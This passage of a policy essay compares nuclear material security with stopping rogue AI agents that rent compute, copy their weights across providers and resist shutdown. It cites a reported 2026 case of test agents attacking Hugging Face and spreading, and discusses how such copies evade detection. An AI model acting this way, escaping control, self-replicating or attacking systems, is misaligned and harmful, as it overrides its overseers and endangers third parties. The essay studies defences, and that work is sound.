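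The check still has some value in this case because it gives the police a name and the freelancer a reason to ask what the machines are for. The provider could also close the account if the freelancer couldn't explain the work.

Providers that don't ask customers for identification are a more serious problem. Qu and colleagues write that a growing number of services accept cryptocurrency for cloud computing and model use. These services may still check identity, but payment in cryptocurrency bypasses the bank that might have checked the customer instead. Qu and colleagues conclude that control by large providers and governments would affect how common self-sovereign agents are, but not whether they exist.

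Even if providers that check identities controlled 99 per cent of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier chips, about 202,000 would remain outside their control, enough for about 25,000 groups of eight. Most of these would already have other users, but a single agent needs very few, and an older or slower chip may be good enough.

Governments can pressure careless providers through their suppliers. Egan and Heim suggest that the United States could ultimately deny chips to countries and companies that don't follow the scheme. In banking, the Financial Action Task Force publishes a list of countries with poor safeguards, and its members look more closely at customers from those countries. A list of careless compute providers could work similarly, though it wouldn't remove the chips they already own.

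Liability would give providers another reason to check customers. A law could make a provider pay for damage an agent does if the provider skipped the required checks. Experience in banking suggests that regulators would also have to enforce the rules. For more than a decade after 1972, US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, although customers also became more evasive.

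### Privacy and the choice of threshold

The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues that broad identification duties in AI would threaten privacy, discourage speech and slow innovation. In its example, an AI company has to ask a business customer how many accounts it wants and what share of them will do security work, and then keep its logs for at least 30 days. Researchers might avoid computer security to escape this scrutiny, leaving fewer people working on defence. Cato wants governments to first try tougher penalties, better enforcement and support for cybersecurity.

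The point about security research is sound, since AI companies' own security tests also look suspicious from outside. Tougher penalties are a weaker alternative because they can deter a freelancer but not an AI agent. Better cybersecurity would help against hijacking, but it would not stop an agent that pays for its machines.

US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim expect their scheme to be much cheaper because it would apply to a handful of very large customers. It would rely on records that providers already keep for billing, so nobody would have to read the customer's data or code. To look for a customer who splits an order among them, providers could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that compares two lists and reveals only the names that appear on both.

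A high threshold exempts ordinary customers from identity checks, but it also exempts a small AI agent. Eight accelerators running continuously use 5,760 accelerator-hours in 30 days, well below the 10,000-hour threshold in the illustrative duty based on Resolution 1540. Lowering the threshold to 5,000 would cover this agent, but also every small company that ran seven or more accelerators continuously.

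A two-level rule seems the most reasonable compromise. Every customer renting accelerators would give a verified name and a contact who could answer questions, but only those renting large clusters would have to disclose their owners, funding and plans. Students and hobbyists would still lose some privacy. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely small rogue agents are to do serious damage, and there is little evidence about that.

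### Tying an agent to a person

Many of the agents that rent compute in the future will be doing so with their owners' permission. A provider that turned away all software would lose this business, so it needs some way to tell whether an agent is acting for someone. Gong proposes a set of checks called "Know Your Agent", written for financial firms, in which a human or company remains legally responsible for whatever the agent does. There are five:

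- Identity: who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it?
- Capability: which model and tools does it use, and what can they do?
- Authority: what may it buy, from whom and for how much?
- Provenance: which instruction led to this particular purchase?
- Recourse: who can pause the agent or reverse what it did?

Checking which payments an agent is authorized to make is probably the most useful check against a rogue agent that has its owner's money. The developer has to set the limits in advance, for example by letting the agent spend up to 500 dollars a day with two approved cloud providers. If the agent tries to open an account with a third, the payment fails and the developer gets a message. Gong recommends placing the limits as close as possible to the wallet that holds the money, so that they still work if the agent's own software misbehaves.

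These checks do less against an agent with its own wallet and no owner, because it could choose not to register. Registration would help only if enough honest agents registered that providers could refuse the rest, and that seems a long way off. Gong cites two studies of agent registries built on ERC-8004, a system for recording agents' identities and reputations on a blockchain. One found that many entries were placeholders with no active agent behind them, and the other found many registrations but little real activity.

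A registry entry is also only as reliable as the identity check on the person it names. If anyone can register an agent under an invented name, the provider has a record but no real person to contact.

### When the customer is the developer

Identity checks are designed for rented compute and work best there. But if OpenAI had rented the machines for its ExploitGym tests from a cloud provider, the provider would have confirmed that its customer was a well-known company with directors, an address and plenty of money. The stated purpose, security testing, would have been accurate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been using compute rented by a verified customer.

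The third step, watching for unusual use, could occasionally help with misappropriated compute. Egan and Heim want providers to notice when a customer buys more than its stated project should need. If an agent used its developer's cloud account to rent another 500 accelerators, the provider could call the developer's named contact and ask whether someone had approved the order. This would work only if the contact checked with the team concerned before saying yes. It would not help if the agent used machines the developer was already paying for.

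Identity checks can't expose a hijacked account, because the real customer has already passed them. But a sudden increase in use might lead the provider to call the customer before the bill arrives.

Egan and Heim also considered extending their scheme to technology companies that use their own data centres. These companies would monitor their compute and keep records, which would bring assigned compute under the rule. But a company would have no customer to identify, so its task would be to record its own jobs and stop any it hadn't approved.

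## Recovering lost nuclear material and stopping an agent whose weights have spread

When fences, vetting and identity checks fail to protect nuclear material, a government has to detect the loss, find the material, and work out whether more is missing. A developer would face a similar emergency if an agent copied its weights to machines outside the developer's control. Police can end the nuclear emergency by recovering the material, but seizing one copy of the weights doesn't remove the others.

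### What governments report

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database holds reports from 145 states on incidents since 1993. It first covered only illicit trafficking, but the IAEA later added all incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material is outside official control, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). The latest fact sheet, dated 23 March according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), sorts 4,626 incidents into three groups.

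| Group | Link to trafficking or malicious use | Incidents, 1993–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Confirmed or likely | 359 | 8% |
| II | Too little information to tell | 1,120 | 24% |
| III | None, or unlikely | 3,147 | 68% |

Very few of these incidents involved material that could go into a bomb. Up to 2018, Group I contained 12 confirmed cases of highly enriched uranium and two of plutonium, according to an older IAEA fact sheet (2019). Most seizures were of a few grams, though some showed signs that the sellers had taken a sample from a larger stock.

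The database also lists 730 thefts and attempted thefts of radioactive material. Nuclear Engineering International reports that almost 55 per cent of them, or about 400, happened during authorised transport. In more than 59 per cent of the transport cases, or roughly 240, nobody has recovered the material.

These figures include only what states choose to report. In 2025, 34 states reported 236 incidents, up from 147 the year before, but the IAEA attributes the rise to late reports of older incidents. The other 111 states may have had nothing to report, or they may have missed incidents or kept quiet about them. Nobody at the Luch institute knew that Leonid Smirnov was stealing uranium, so the thefts could not have been reported before his arrest.

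### Searching for what is missing

The United States set up a nuclear search team in the mid-1970s, after an extortionist claimed to have hidden a nuclear bomb in Boston. The team, now called the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, sends scientists with radiation detectors to search on foot, by road and from the air.

Such searches can work well. In January 2023, a caesium capsule smaller than a fingertip fell off a truck along 1,400 km of road in Western Australia. Searchers found it within about a week after the loss was noticed, using a detector on a vehicle moving at 70 km an hour. But highly enriched uranium emits much weaker radiation than caesium, and a lead container can hide it from a passing vehicle. A search team therefore usually needs a tip about where to look, and police often get one by posing as buyers.

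### A purchase in Moldova

In June 2011, Moldovan investigators learned of a group selling uranium from Transdnestr, a separatist region of the country. The group had a potential buyer in North Africa, but undercover police reached the sellers first. They arrested six people and seized 4.4 grams of highly enriched uranium, which the sellers had offered as a sample for 420,000 euros, according to The Moscow Times (2011). The sellers claimed to have another 9 kg, for which they wanted 23 million euros.

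If the 9 kg existed, it was about a third of what a crude bomb would need. The police never found it. The ringleader, a colonel, escaped, and investigators couldn't tell whether he had more material, according to *Smugglers Tried to Sell Nuclear Material to ISIS*. The report also says that in several Moldovan cases the police made arrests soon after the first exchange of money and samples, so they mostly caught middlemen.

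Waiting might have led the police to the main stock, but it might also have let the other buyer get it. The US Senate Foreign Relations Committee's staff report on the case, *Enhancing Non-Proliferation Partnerships in the Black Sea Region* (2011), opens by commending Moldova for interrupting the sale.

A similar operation in Georgia in 2006 shows how easily such a purchase can go wrong. A smuggler named Oleg Khintsagov was trying to sell 2 to 3 kg of enriched uranium, and an undercover agent persuaded him to bring a sample to Tbilisi, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Uranium Smuggling Case*. He carried it in plastic bags in his pocket. Bronner's *100 Grams (and Counting...)* recounts that the investigators came to the final meeting without cash and almost lost him. The police seized about 100 grams (officially 79.5), but not the kilograms he had advertised.

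### Tracing the uranium

Scientists can learn a good deal from a few grams. They compare the mixture of isotopes, the impurities and the packaging with samples of known origin, and they can estimate when somebody last purified the uranium. Enriched uranium contains a little uranium-234, which slowly decays into thorium-230, with a half-life of about 245,000 years. Purification removes the thorium, so any that is there now has formed since. Over a few decades, the ratio is close to

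thorium-230 atoms ÷ uranium-234 atoms ≈ 0.693 × years since purification ÷ 245,000

Uranium purified in 1993 and seized in 2011 would contain about 51 thorium-230 atoms for every million uranium-234 atoms. If the purification left some thorium in the uranium, the sample will look older than it is.

In the Moldovan case, this kind of work connected three seizures. The Center for Public Integrity (2015) reported that police had found identically packaged containers in Bulgaria in 1999, in Paris in 2001 and in Chisinau, the Moldovan capital, in 2011. American and French analysts concluded that all three came from the same stockpile, which officials believed dated from the early 1990s. Each time, the sellers said there was more material. Experts who studied the incidents found this credible, though nobody has proved it.

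Investigators could trace the material to a probable common source, but they couldn't determine from this who had the rest or how much there was. Tracing also depends on cooperation from whoever made the material. After the Georgian seizure, Russian experts reportedly could not establish where the uranium came from.

### A stolen kilogram and a copied file

If a plant's operators know they have lost 9 kg of uranium, the police can stop searching once they have recovered 9 kg. Partial recovery also helps, because a thief left with 1 kg can't build a bomb from it.

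A developer whose weights have leaked has no such total to aim for. The thief, or the agent itself, may have made two copies or two thousand, and deleting 19 of 20 copies still leaves one complete model. Tracing is also less informative. A developer can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short number that a program calculates from the file. But every exact copy has the same fingerprint, so the developer can't use it to tell who made a particular copy or when. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and a provider scanning its storage won't recognise an encrypted copy.

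However, a file of weights does nothing until somebody runs it, and storing it costs much less than running it. At an illustrative price of $20 a month for a one-terabyte file, the $384 that would rent eight accelerators for one day would store the file for 19 months. An agent with no compute can't hack anyone or earn money to rent more, although somebody else could restart it later from a stored copy. So people responding to the emergency should look first for the machines running the model, and only then for stored copies.

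In his essay for Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball calls the cost of computation the only intrinsic limit on how far agents can copy themselves. He expects competition to drive down what agents can earn from freelance work, which would make crime more attractive. He says he has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release self-sustaining agents on purpose. Nuclear recovery assumes that the lawful owner wants the material back, but people who released agents deliberately would not want them recovered.

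### One owner or many providers

Stopping an agent is much easier while all its copies are on one company's machines.

| | One owner's machines | Several providers and countries |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop it | The owner | Each provider, on its own machines |
| What they have to find | Every machine running the model | Every account the agent controls |
| Authority to act | Ownership | Contracts, or court orders in each country |
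| If they miss a copy | It stays on the owner's machines, if containment holds | It may rent more machines and spread again |

Even the easier case took OpenAI nine days in July 2026. The chance of missing a copy grows quickly with the number of providers. If an agent has copies with 20 providers and each has a 95 per cent chance of finding all the copies it hosts, the chance that all 20 succeed is 36 per cent.

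Responders may still stop the agent if they shut down copies faster than it makes them. Suppose each running copy sets up one new copy every ten days, and providers take an average of five days to find and shut down a copy. Each copy then produces an average of half a new copy before it is shut down, so 100 copies would dwindle to about one after seven generations. If providers take 20 days, each copy produces two, and the number doubles with every generation until money or available accelerators run out.

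Police have some experience of removing software that has spread across many computers. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of the servers behind Emotet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread other malicious software. That April, they used the network's own update system to remove Emotet from infected machines. By November, criminals had rebuilt it. Emotet also relied on command servers that police could seize, whereas each copy of a self-sustaining agent could work without the others.

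Like the Moldovan police, investigators would have to choose between acting on the first copy they find and watching it in the hope that it leads them to others. If providers suspended accounts one at a time, the agent might notice and move, which is an argument for preparing quietly and acting everywhere at once. But unlike uranium, an agent might multiply while investigators watch it, so long surveillance seems unwise unless responders can stop it from making new copies.

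Investigators could also adapt undercover purchases. Because a rogue agent would be buying compute, they would have to pose as sellers. They could advertise cheap accelerators with no identity check and wait for an agent to upload its weights. They would then have a copy of the model and a payment to trace, without having to run the model.

### Last resorts and response teams

If an agent had spread so widely that nobody could find its copies one by one, governments would need a method that worked on all of them. Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three options in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) and found that existing tools might not be effective. All three would be very costly.

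- An electromagnetic pulse: a nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth could damage power grids and electronics over a large area. It would also cut off electricity and communications for everyone living there, and another nuclear state might mistake it for an attack. Shielded data centres might survive.
- A global internet shutdown: the internet has no central switch, so governments and network operators around the world would have to cooperate. Hospitals, banks and the people fighting the agent would lose their connections, while copies of the agent could keep running on the machines they already had.
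- Specialised AI: developers could build programs to hunt down the agent's copies or compete with them for compute. These programs would have to enter computers without the owners' permission, they could get out of control themselves, and somebody would need to have built them before the emergency.

These costs are a good reason to spend money on stopping an agent earlier. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) calls for "preparing dedicated teams and prepositioning resources" in case a malicious AI escapes human control. Generous and Cook work at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and Pruet is a guest scientist there. They doubt that deterrence would work on a rogue AI, which may not respond to sanctions, lawsuits or even force.

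They also want researchers to have a computer, cut off from all networks, on which they could study rogue AI in realistic conditions. Their third recommendation is more secrecy, because developers train models on public text that includes methods for detecting malicious behaviour. They compare this to giving an adversary "our war plans". Secrecy may be right for the details of a particular response plan, but providers in many countries need to see a plan before they can rehearse it.

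The paper says little about what the teams would do. At a minimum, they would need a contact at every large provider who could act at night, legal authority to order a shutdown, and a way to recognise the model by its behaviour if its fingerprint has changed. Moldova's experience suggests that preparing early helps. The IAEA had been training Moldovan officials since 2009 and had supplied the hand-held radiation detectors that the officials used in the 2011 seizure.

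No government appears to have announced a standing team with the authority to shut down a rogue AI at several companies. The closest equivalents are probably the computer emergency response teams that many countries have set up to deal with hacking. The METR and Redwood investigators went to OpenAI only after the attack, to study it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants playing senior US officials had to respond to a cyberattack before they knew whether a foreign state or an AI was responsible.

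### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Some critics think AI policy should stop borrowing from nuclear history altogether, but most of them are thinking of treaties between states. The 43 works that Hatz reviewed cover the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Protection against thieves and insiders is not one of these four areas, though at least one work deals with cybersecurity at nuclear plants.

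*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues against an IAEA for AI. It describes nuclear nonproliferation as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. It also argues that AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways, and each affects nuclear security differently.

Nuclear technology has a few important uses, while AI has thousands, most of them harmless. This is a serious problem for a government deciding which countries may have chips. It matters less to the owner of a data centre, who only has to decide which jobs to allow on their own machines. Even that can be hard, as OpenAI's security tests showed.

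Second, they argue that AI has no equivalent of plutonium. Smugglers get chips past export controls, Chinese companies may eventually match the few firms that now dominate production, and better algorithms reduce the compute a developer needs. This weakens any plan to keep compute away from an agent that can rent it from careless providers. But an owner can still lock an agent out of a particular machine even if similar machines are on sale worldwide.

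Finally, they argue that a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This difference may make nuclear security a weaker model for AI than they suggest. The IAEA can define a significant quantity of plutonium because a bomb needs a minimum amount. Accelerator-hours have no comparable minimum, so any limit on unexplained use will be somewhat arbitrary.

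Horowitz and Kahn would rather learn from bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set and apply standards for widely used products and services. Much of nuclear security already works similarly, since it relies on national licences and standards and needs no export cartel.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes a harder objection from a recent *Foreign Affairs* article, which argues that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. Once a developer has published a model's weights, recovering copies is pointless because any group or agent can download another. Controls on the machines could still stop an agent built on a published model, because it needs compute to run. The objection also doesn't apply to most of the agents in the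 Hugging Face attack, which ran on an unreleased model.

Historians' objections also carry less weight for nuclear security. Some writers Hatz reviewed warn against drawing conclusions from the Cold War because it happened only once, but nuclear security has a record of hundreds of thefts and attempted thefts and decades of experience with insiders. None of those cases involved an adversary that could copy itself, so the record is most useful for judging how guards, managers and officials behave.

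Some of the domestic lessons in Hatz's review apply to the companies that run agents. One work recommends that developers decide in advance which events they must report. Doing so might have helped OpenAI's staff when they received the alert on 27 June 2026. Another is about nuclear liability laws, which often make the plant's operator pay for an accident. A similar law for compute would give the owner a financial reason to find every running copy quickly.

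Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful in one respect. The US president can order a nuclear launch alone, and she points out that the heads of AI companies also make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. A company could require several people to approve a release of weights while letting any one of several officers stop a running model. If an officer stopped it by mistake, the company would lose some hours of work and could restart the model after checking.
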